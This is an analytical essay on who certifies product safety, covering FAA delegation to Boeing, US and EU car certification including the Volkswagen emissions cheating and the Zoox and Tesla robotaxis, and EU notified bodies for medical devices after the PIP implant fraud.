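Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The pilots' manuals must describe any such system and what to do when it fails. Manufacturers must also disclose any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem they need software to correct. They must report any new discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have told the FAA.

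Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, and probably about the 2012 simulator test, whatever it called the system. It could not have removed MCAS from the manual. The maximum penalty for a knowing violation is $1 million, far less than the almost $400 million Boeing had at stake in its Southwest deal. The duty still matters, because a manufacturer could no longer easily claim, as Boeing did, that it had no obligation to share such test results.

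The Act also bars the FAA from delegating a finding of compliance, or the review of a safety assessment, for any design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until the FAA has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behavior. With MCAS, this would have meant checking the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But the FAA can exempt a task by calling it routine, and the rule covers only assumptions about people, not, for example, how often a sensor fails. The rule also depends on someone recognizing that a failure could be that serious, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical.

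According to notes in the U.S. Code, earlier legislation directed the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, subject to exceptions. The 2020 Act removed that instruction.

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve anyone who joins the unit of a company that designs aircraft, engines or propellers. The agency has 30 days to decide on each nominee and can withdraw its approval at any time. At large manufacturers, it must also assign advisers to the unit members who make findings of compliance, which partly restores the system from before 2005. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. The Act would have protected the right of unit members who worried about MCAS to call the FAA, but it wouldn't have required them to do so.

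Some provisions deal with the FAA's own weaknesses. Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts. It also gave the FAA's certification staff a formal way to appeal decisions. Senior officials must disclose any private contact with the manufacturer about a pending appeal. These rules partly address the problem of managers siding with Boeing against their own engineers, as had happened before. The head of the FAA still makes the final decision, and no court can review it.

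### Pressure on the people who sign

Boeing still nominates, employs and pays the members of its unit. The Act therefore makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work. Interference means "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to influence the member. It also means giving the member other duties that conflict with the work for the FAA. Members report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and passes the results to the FAA.

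In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy to put this into practice. It requires companies to monitor and investigate every allegation of interference, report the outcome, and train unit members in the policy. It also gives members a clear route to speak to FAA certification officials at any time. This matters because the company otherwise investigates complaints about its own managers.

The 2020 Act also required a panel of 24 experts from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers to examine Boeing. Each recommendation needed the support of 18 of them. Their findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. After more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, the panel concluded that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation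 but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough first. The panel thought this affected how well the unit's members could do their work for the FAA.

Some members told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, ABC 17 News reported in *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Panel members later told Congress that managers with access to information about safety investigations also decided promotions and transfers, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

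These findings expose a weakness in the ban on interference. A manager who threatens a unit member is clearly breaking the law, but one who gives her a poor raise nine months after an unwelcome finding is much harder to catch. The interviews show that some members thought this could happen, though they can't show how often it does. A member who expects to be punished for a finding may soften it even if no one pressures her.

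In April 2024, SPEEA (2024), a union that represents Boeing engineers, alleged that managers had retaliated against two employees it represents who insisted that the company re-evaluate earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 in light of new FAA advice. The union filed a labor complaint to get Boeing's report to the FAA on the incident.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had addressed 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both.

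### The door plug and the return of authority

On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Claims Journal (2025) reports that four key bolts were missing. Nobody on board was seriously injured. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for two weeks and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX aircraft since 2019, so this aircraft had passed the agency's final check. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for failings in how it built aircraft and oversaw safety, and the FAA for ineffective inspections and audits, according to MPR News (2025). The FAA's final check had not made up for weak inspection earlier in production, and an inspector checking a finished aircraft will struggle to see bolts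 behind a cabin wall.

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. On September 12, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for certificates. A Boeing employee had also pressed a unit member to sign off a MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had banned such interference nearly three years before the earliest of these violations.

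Two weeks later the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. From September 29, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. The violations were by then at least 19 months old and Boeing had started a safety and quality plan after the door-plug failure, though the timing still looks odd. The FAA was also raising the production cap, which reached 47 aircraft a month by the summer of 2026.

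On July 17, 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20. It explained that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did.

### What the alternating weeks can show

Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's is a reasonable way to compare them, because the same factories build the aircraft in both sets of weeks. If Boeing's inspectors recorded far fewer defects than the FAA's, leniency would be the obvious explanation.

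This works well for common defects. Suppose, for illustration, that a line builds 40 aircraft a month for eight months, and the FAA and Boeing each certify half of them, or 160 aircraft. FAA inspectors record an average of five defects per aircraft, and Boeing's inspectors record four. If defects occur independently, that difference is about four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

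Rare defects are much harder to detect. Suppose Boeing's inspectors missed a dangerous defect that the FAA would have caught in one out of every 200 aircraft. There would be a 45% chance that none of Boeing's 160 aircraft had such a defect. If one did, the findings still wouldn't include it, because inspectors can only record what they notice, and it might come to light years later, in service.

Two sets of inspectors can also agree because both miss the same things. The FAA's final check had already passed an aircraft with four missing bolts, so matching the FAA's results is a fairly undemanding standard. The comparison is also almost no help in detecting design errors, because an aircraft with a dangerous flaw in its approved design would pass in either week.

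Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own and that Boeing's authority depended on the result, so they may have been more careful than they will be in 2028. A fixed timetable would also let a company hold back a doubtful aircraft until its own staff's turn to certify. That is only a possibility, but the FAA could have ruled it out by choosing at random who would certify each aircraft.

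When it announced its conclusion, the FAA did not say how many certificates or findings there were, how serious the findings were, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable, so readers cannot check the comparison from the announcement. The FAA's stated reasons concern production quality, but the 2019 conditions also covered Boeing's compliance and design processes.

A better argument for returning certification to Boeing is that the FAA has few inspectors and the final check is a poor use of their time. The FAA expects them to spend more time watching critical assembly work and looking for trends in quality. An inspector on the assembly line is more likely to see a panel without bolts than one who arrives when the cabin is finished. The FAA could then supervise Boeing more closely while Boeing signs the certificates than it did when the FAA signed them. This depends on the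 FAA moving the inspectors, and on their doing better than the inspections and audits that failed before the door plug blew out.

### Europe approves the organization

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's design organization, which then checks compliance in its own name. The manufacturer's employees aren't authorized to act on EASA's behalf. To qualify, the company needs an internal system that controls the whole design process, with independent monitoring. EASA can accept the company's compliance documents without further verification or investigate any of them. If it finds a problem that could affect safety, the company has at most 21 working days to show that it has taken corrective action, and EASA can suspend or revoke the approval.

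Europe in some ways leaves more to the company than the United States does. Winkeler and colleagues explain that the European company verifies all of its compliance data, while an American unit verifies only the share the FAA has delegated to it. They argue that working in its own name makes the company feel more accountable, and that acting for the FAA could weaken that feeling. The argument is plausible, but an engineer worried about her next raise faces much the same pressure under both systems.

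EASA decides separately how closely to examine each part of a project. Under EU rules, its "level of involvement" depends on how likely the company is to have missed a non-compliance and how much that could affect safety. New flight-control software from a company with little experience of it would rate high on both. If an experienced manufacturer moves a galley, EASA probably doesn't need to examine the change.

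This sends scarce experts where they are most needed if the estimates are good. But the regulator bases the estimates partly on what the company tells it. If Boeing had persuaded EASA that MCAS was a small addition to the speed trim system, both estimates would have been too low. The 2020 American rule is cruder, since it requires a check of human-factors assumptions for every critical feature, however good the company's record. It is therefore more expensive, but also harder for a trusted company to avoid.

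### The push for speed in 2026

The FAA is now under pressure to certify aircraft faster. In August 2026 it certified the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of an aircraft already in service, after a process of more than eight years, according to AVweb. The FAA says an amended type certificate typically takes three to five years, and certification of a completely new aircraft five to nine. The 777X is more than five years behind its original schedule. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for shorter timelines and warned that the United States could otherwise fall behind China.

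Delay does harm, but the MAX 7's eight years don't show how much of the time the FAA wasted. Boeing had its own difficulties with the aircraft, and the FAA was reviewing it while people were learning how much the agency had missed on the first MAX.

In June 2026 the FAA proposed updating its standards for airliners and their engines. When a design doesn't fit the existing rules, the agency writes special conditions for it, grants an exemption or accepts another way of reaching the same level of safety. It has made many of these decisions repeatedly, and it now wants to write them into the regulations. The agency would also align some requirements with Europe's, and it expects to save time and money without reducing safety (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). Public comments closed on September 24, and the FAA has set no date for a final rule.

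This seems sensible for technology that the FAA knows well, because arguing the same case for every new aircraft takes up engineers' time and teaches them little. But a manufacturer could present a new feature as a familiar one that the rules already cover, as Boeing did with MCAS. The proposal changes the standards but not who applies them. Under the 2020 Act, the FAA would still have to check how the manufacturer expects pilots to react before delegating findings on a critical feature. Congress would have to amend the Act before the FAA could skip that check to save time.

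## Cars: self-certification in the United States, prior approval in Europe

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe approve a new aircraft design before it carries passengers. European regulators also approve new car designs in advance, but in the United States carmakers certify their own. Both systems for cars have operated for decades, often with the same manufacturers, and both have allowed dangerous or illegal cars to be sold.

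### How American carmakers certify their own cars

Congress created the American system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The regulator, today the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the safety standards. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets every applicable standard and attaches a permanent label to the vehicle as the certificate. NHTSA describes its job as setting performance requirements, overseeing compliance, and investigating when a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

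The law does not prescribe a method for certification, so a manufacturer can rely on crash tests, simulations or engineering calculations. However, it may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know the certificate was false.

NHTSA checks some of these certificates by buying new cars from dealers and paying independent laboratories to test them. Because the agency picks the cars, a manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one. NHTSA can afford to test only a small share of models each year, and only against some of the standards. A single test can reveal a lot about a design, which every car of that model shares, but it will usually miss a rare production fault, such as an occasional bad weld.

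Faults like that emerge later, through complaints, crash reports and warranty claims. A car can also meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect, such as a fuel line that leaks after three years. In either case the manufacturer has to notify owners and fix the problem for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. The system depends on these repairs, and in the early 2020s manufacturers recalled around 30 million vehicles a year in the United States, roughly twice as many as they sold.

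Manufacturers can now fix some recalled vehicles by changing their software, without bringing them to a garage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 because they braked unexpectedly when cyclists or motorcyclists came near. Two motorcyclists had been injured in collisions. Zoox changed the software, and NHTSA closed its investigation after analyzing the company's data (Varghese, 2025, *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*).

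### Why this works for ordinary cars

The 1966 Act requires safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". Under the brake standard, for example, a car traveling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 meters in a test that limits how hard the driver may press the pedal. Courts have enforced this requirement. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent an airbag standard back to the regulator because it described the crash-test dummy so loosely that two laboratories could have tested the same car and gotten different results.

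With a standard this precise, it matters less who judges the evidence, because anyone with a test track can check whether a car meets it. The regulator still makes the difficult judgments, such as how short a stopping distance should be, when it writes the standard.

Cars also fail in ways that people can see and usually recover from. Suppose a defect kills one person a year for every 100,000 cars on the road. A model with a million cars in use will cause about ten deaths a year, enough for someone to notice a pattern, and the manufacturer can then repair the remaining cars. This is a grim way to find a defect, but each crash kills only a few people, whereas an airliner crash can kill hundreds.

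Someone still has to recognize that a pattern of failures points to a defect. General Motors (GM) fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew about problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began its recall in 2014. In 2007, NHTSA staff proposed investigating airbag failures in some of these cars, but the agency decided against it. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

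NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law then allowed. GM paid far more elsewhere, including $900 million to settle a criminal case and almost $600 million through the fund. Liability therefore provided much more of the deterrent than the regulator did. The Act preserves that liability, because complying with a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from it under common law. Shavell's model supports this combination, in which regulation sets a minimum and lawsuits add to it.

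The regulator also depends on manufacturers to report crashes promptly. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Such delays matter most for automated vehicles, because one faulty software update can affect a whole fleet within days.

### Type approval in Europe

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model in the European Union applies to the approval authority of one member state. A "technical service", usually a testing company that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles or watches the manufacturer test them. If the results meet the rules, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer can sell it throughout the EU. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each car declaring that it matches the approved type, and the authority checks that production continues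 to match it.

The European system combines third-party assessment with certification kept by the regulator. An outside body, called a technical service, assesses most of the evidence, the authority approves the design, and the manufacturer certifies each car. For some requirements, the manufacturer's own laboratory can act as the technical service.

Prior approval can stop a non-compliant design before anyone drives it. The manufacturer also learns whether its design complies before it builds 100,000 cars, an assurance that an American manufacturer with an unusual design may badly want. But a manufacturer can choose which country to apply in, and it pays for the tests. An authority that gets a reputation for being difficult may lose business to another country's authority, whose approvals are equally valid.

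### What the comparisons find

In *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles*, Flannagan and colleagues (2018) used detailed crash records to compare occupants' risk of serious injury or death in similar crashes in cars built to European and American rules. For frontal and side crashes typical of American roads, they estimated a risk of 2.3% in the European cars and 3.5% in the American cars. For rollovers, they estimated 12.8% in the European cars and 7.1% in the American cars. The estimates are uncertain and don't show that either set of cars is safer overall.

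Even if one system's cars had clearly performed better, that would have been weak evidence about who should certify cars. The two systems also have different standards, so a car might do better in rollovers because it had to pass a stricter roof-strength test, regardless of who checked that it passed.

Death rates are even weaker evidence. About 12 per 100,000 Americans die on the roads each year, compared with four to five in the EU, but Americans also drive more and differ from Europeans in their vehicles, speeds, seat-belt use and roads. Canada, which also lets manufacturers self-certify, has a rate of about five. Within the EU, Romania's rate is around four times Sweden's, although both countries accept the same type approvals. Romania's cars are older, a difference unrelated to who certified them. Certification may affect these rates, but nobody could isolate its effect from national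 totals.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Carmakers certify the crash safety of the cars they sell in the United States, but the Clean Air Act requires them to get an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a new model. Volkswagen obtained these certificates for diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, and nearly half a million of those cars had software designed to cheat emissions tests.

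The EPA relied mainly on manufacturers' own results and repeated some of the tests in its laboratory. In a laboratory emissions test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect a test. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

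Repeating the test would not have helped the EPA, because the car would have recognized the second test too. By contrast, the FAA would probably have learned a lot by running its own simulator test of the 737 MAX. An applicant that is prepared to cheat is harder to regulate, because the regulator needs evidence that the applicant can't predict.

Researchers at West Virginia University collected such evidence in 2013. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had commissioned them to measure diesel emissions on American roads. They drove three cars fitted with portable equipment through cities, on highways and up hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed near or below the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the equipment,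 or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit on the road.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses and recalled cars for a software fix that didn't solve the problem. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels. Prior approval had failed to catch the cheating for years, but the regulators' power to refuse the next certificate helped force the confession. NHTSA has no equivalent power over a new car's safety.

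The same software had passed European type approval, and most of the 11 million affected cars were in the EU. From 2017 European rules added an on-road emissions test. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each member state to test vehicles already approved, at a rate of at least one for every 40,000 new registrations the year before, with a minimum of five tests. The European Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle.

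With these changes Europe moved toward the American practice of testing cars after sale, while keeping prior approval. Fifty tests are still very few for a large market, but they should deter cheating more than one might expect, because a manufacturer does not know which cars the authorities will test, and one bad result can expose every car of that type.

### Zoox's car without a driver

The American system depends on standards fitting the product, and many of them assume a human driver. The brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires brakes that a driver can work with a "foot control", and its stopping test specifies how hard to press the pedal. A self-driving car may stop in much less than 70 meters but have no pedal to press.

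In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified a robotaxi with no conventional driving controls as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA (2025) called the company an outlier for certifying the vehicle itself when it could have applied for an exemption. Zoox later maintained that it had acted in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. NHTSA read them as requiring hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors even in a vehicle that only a computer would drive.

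NHTSA demanded an explanation in September 2022 and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. It inspected two vehicles and in December 2024 gave Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. Zoox applied for an exemption in June 2025, and on August 4 NHTSA granted one for demonstration vehicles and closed the inquiry. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the standards. It took three years to resolve the status of the 64-vehicle fleet, and NHTSA made no final ruling that the original certificate was false.

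Zoox needed a different exemption to run a commercial service. NHTSA (2026) published the application and invited comments until April 10. At the end of July, NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors and crash protection. The legal ground was that complying with them would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard.

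Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years but can't sell them to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The company must file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, and publish maps of where it operates. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the agency can also expand what it allows as the technology matures.

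For this product, the United States replaced self-certification with prior approval. NHTSA had to judge whether an unusual vehicle was as safe overall as a conventional one, which is much harder than measuring a stopping distance. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, was confident about the vehicle's equipment but said the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system behaved properly. The cap and the reports let NHTSA learn how the system behaves while relatively few vehicles are on the road.

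### Tesla tries the same route

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

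A week later the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026). Some requests concern whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them, which could violate a ban on disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA also pointed to its 2022 statement that further changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before anyone could sell a vehicle that only a computer can drive, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

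Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30 and marked the entire response confidential. Rivers (2026) quotes the one-sentence public version in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. NHTSA could still require a version that the public can read. After receiving the response, the agency had not said that the Cybercab failed any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

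Meanwhile Tesla expanded, and by mid-November it had 773 Cybercabs registered in Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that the company then started rides in Dallas and invited some customers near Austin to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription.

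Tesla has an obvious reason to prefer self-certification. Its strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions, and an exemption would cap its output. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the company as betting that its reading of the rules will stand, or that Washington will change them first. A change is quite possible, since the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for automated vehicles in June 2026, according to SlashGear's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026). NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them.

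The threatened fines probably won't change Tesla's decisions. If Tesla doesn't answer the order fully, it faces a fine of as much as $27,874 for each day, and the total for connected violations can't exceed roughly $139 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. Tesla would take in that much revenue by selling about 4,600 Cybercabs at $29,990 each. A finding that the car breaks the standards would be far more serious, because Tesla could not legally keep selling it as built and could not fix the missing brake pedal with a software update.

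### When the rules describe an older product

Tesla's certification of a car without a brake pedal depends on a legal argument about which standards apply, and testing the car cannot settle that argument. Tesla may well be right that a brake pedal is useless in a car without a driver, but when certification depends on interpretation, the manufacturer's conflict of interest matters again.

Meeting the old standards would also prove little about how well a car drives itself. They cover brakes, lights and crash protection, and no federal standard yet measures automated driving. Morrison expects the first ones that do by the end of the Trump administration. Until then, a robotaxi could meet every federal standard and still drive into a construction zone. The gap is wider for frontier AI models, since there are hardly any agreed tests to certify them against.

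Regulators can at least learn something from early failures if the fleet is small and the reports are good. Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes to NHTSA by mid-November, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin moving at less than 8 km/h, and nobody was hurt. Tesla withheld its description of the other four, which involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, one of them traveling at 85 km/h. Eight crashes are too few to show whether the Cybercab is safe, and outsiders can't learn much from the faster ones without the descriptions.

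Europe also limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 per model per year while it gains experience, according to Soha. In the United States, a cap applies only to companies that ask for an exemption. Zoox accepted a cap and a public review, while Tesla faces neither as long as its certificate stands. This gives the next manufacturer a reason to certify its own vehicles and defend that decision later if challenged, rather than ask for an exemption.

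NHTSA could remove much of that advantage if Congress let it require manufacturers to declare, before the first sale, every standard they consider inapplicable. The agency would rule only on those claims, and manufacturers would still certify the rest themselves. Ordinary cars would go on sale as they do now. A company with an unusual design would have to wait for a ruling, which would need a firm deadline because NHTSA spent three years on Zoox.

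## Medical devices: private certifiers in Europe, the FDA in the United States

The United States and Europe swap roles on medical devices. The US government lets carmakers certify their own cars, but it decides itself whether a new heart valve may go on sale. The EU leaves that decision to certifiers, mostly private companies, which the manufacturer chooses and pays.

### Who decides, by risk class

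| Risk | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, such as sticking plasters | Class I: the manufacturer declares conformity itself | Class I: usually no review before sale |
| Middle, such as infusion pumps | Classes IIa and IIb: a notified body certifies | Class II: the FDA usually decides, sometimes after an accredited third party has reviewed the application |
| Highest, such as heart valves | Class III: a notified body certifies, and for some devices an expert panel gives an opinion first | Class III: the FDA decides |

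In Europe the manufacturer always signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on its product. For devices above class I, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, so in practice the notified body makes the final decision. National authorities don't approve individual devices, though they can order one off the market.

In the United States, the riskiest devices need "premarket approval", which requires the manufacturer to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective. Most middle-risk devices take an easier route, the 510(k), which only requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. *From Registry to Reality* recounts that the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, called for an end to the 510(k) route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. It also notes that only a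 minority of manufacturers seeking premarket approval have to run randomized, blinded trials. Keeping the decision with the regulator therefore doesn't guarantee a demanding standard.

### How notified bodies work

An EU member state designates and supervises each notified body. A manufacturer can hire a notified body from any member state, and the body's certificate is valid throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act also gives notified bodies a role.

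A manufacturer can therefore avoid a strict certifier, as a carmaker can avoid a strict approval authority. The evidence about notified bodies is more anecdotal than the evidence about pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where an experiment tested how payment by the audited firm affects auditors' reports. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant with a design known to be dangerous, and a Slovak notified body was prepared to certify it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email in which one notified body describes itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treats clinical data as commercially sensitive.

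Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge certifiers' work. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that when British researchers tried to find out who had approved 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, and on what clinical evidence, only four manufacturers supplied the data.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in southern France, told its notified body that it filled its breast implants with an approved medical silicone. For about a decade it filled most of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

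The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system, the procedures a factory uses to make sure its products match the design. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

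The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud after surgeons reported that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. In March 2010 it sent inspectors to the factory, where they found evidence of the industrial silicone, and it stopped sales that month. By then around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants, and some estimates reach 400,000. A British expert review in 2012 concluded that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

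An auditor could have detected the fraud without opening an implant, by comparing PIP's purchases of approved silicone with its implant sales. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of approved silicone, so invoices for only 5 tonnes would show that most of the gel came from somewhere else. PIP could have forged invoices too, but an auditor could have checked them with the supplier.

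The PIP case resembles Volkswagen's more than Boeing's, because the applicant set out to deceive and knew when the check was coming. A government inspector who gave the same notice and read the same files would probably have missed the industrial silicone too. The FDA inspected PIP in 2000, when the company wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States. It sent a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice and did not approve the implants. That inspection concerned a different product, so it doesn't show that the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud, but the inspectors evidently considered the factory badly run, although TÜV Rheinland was willing to certify it.

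### Whether the certifier has to pay

PIP became insolvent, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem in practice. Its victims turned to TÜV Rheinland, which could pay.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown the certifier that PIP was not using an approved silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law had required of the certifier. In February 2017 the court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The law firm Bristows adds that the court recognized a general duty of due diligence but found that the directive gave patients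 no direct or unrestricted claim against a notified body, which left national law to decide who could sue.

This put TÜV Rheinland in a favorable legal position, because it had to investigate any signs of fraud it saw but didn't have to look where it would most likely have seen them.

National courts reached different results. German courts had rejected such claims, but a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, as the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed the appeal court's decision in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence from September 2006 onward. In a second case, in January 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional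 payments of €60 million to about 20,000 women.

Payments on that scale could change how a certifier behaves. If one client in 1,000 were committing a fraud that would cost its certifier €60 million, the expected liability would be €60,000 per client, which could easily exceed the profit from certifying a small manufacturer. The certifier would then have good reason to check invoices. It might also raise its fees or turn away small manufacturers with risky products.

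### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The EU responded to PIP by giving notified bodies more duties and supervising them more closely. It issued a recommendation and interim rules in 2013, then passed the Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices every year. At least once every five years, they must also visit unannounced and test devices during the visit, which could have exposed PIP's gel. A lead auditor should normally stay with a manufacturer for no more than three consecutive years.

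Experts from the Commission and other member states now join national authorities in assessing any company that wants to become a notified body. This makes it harder for one lenient country to approve a weak certifier whose certificates would be valid across the whole market. The regulation also bars manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals.

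Few certifiers had qualified when the new rules took effect. Manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices they had sold for years, and had to supply stronger clinical evidence. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the resulting bottlenecks and the risk that critical devices would disappear from the market. The EU postponed the deadlines for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. It now has 51 notified bodies for medical devices, but certification can still take 13 to 18 months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce uprościć przepisy o wyrobach medycznych*.

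Long waits hurt small companies most, and small companies make up about 90% of the industry. A shortage of certifiers does make them more independent, because a manufacturer that has waited a year for one can't credibly threaten to leave for an easier one. But it is a harmful way to achieve independence, partly because patients lose useful devices that manufacturers drop rather than recertify.

The Commission's evaluation found that the regulation had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but that its costs were often disproportionate. It attributed part of the shortage to the slow designation of certifiers. Independent certification in a new field could run into the same problem, because a law can create demand for certifiers immediately, while training and vetting them takes years.

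### The revision proposed in 2025

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the system. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Instead, notified bodies would review them periodically, depending on the risk. Routine audits would take place every two years, and some could be remote, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Some software would move down to class I, where the manufacturer alone certifies it.

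AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only when safety data justified them or an authority requested them. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) argues that unannounced audits on a fixed schedule add little when a company consistently complies.

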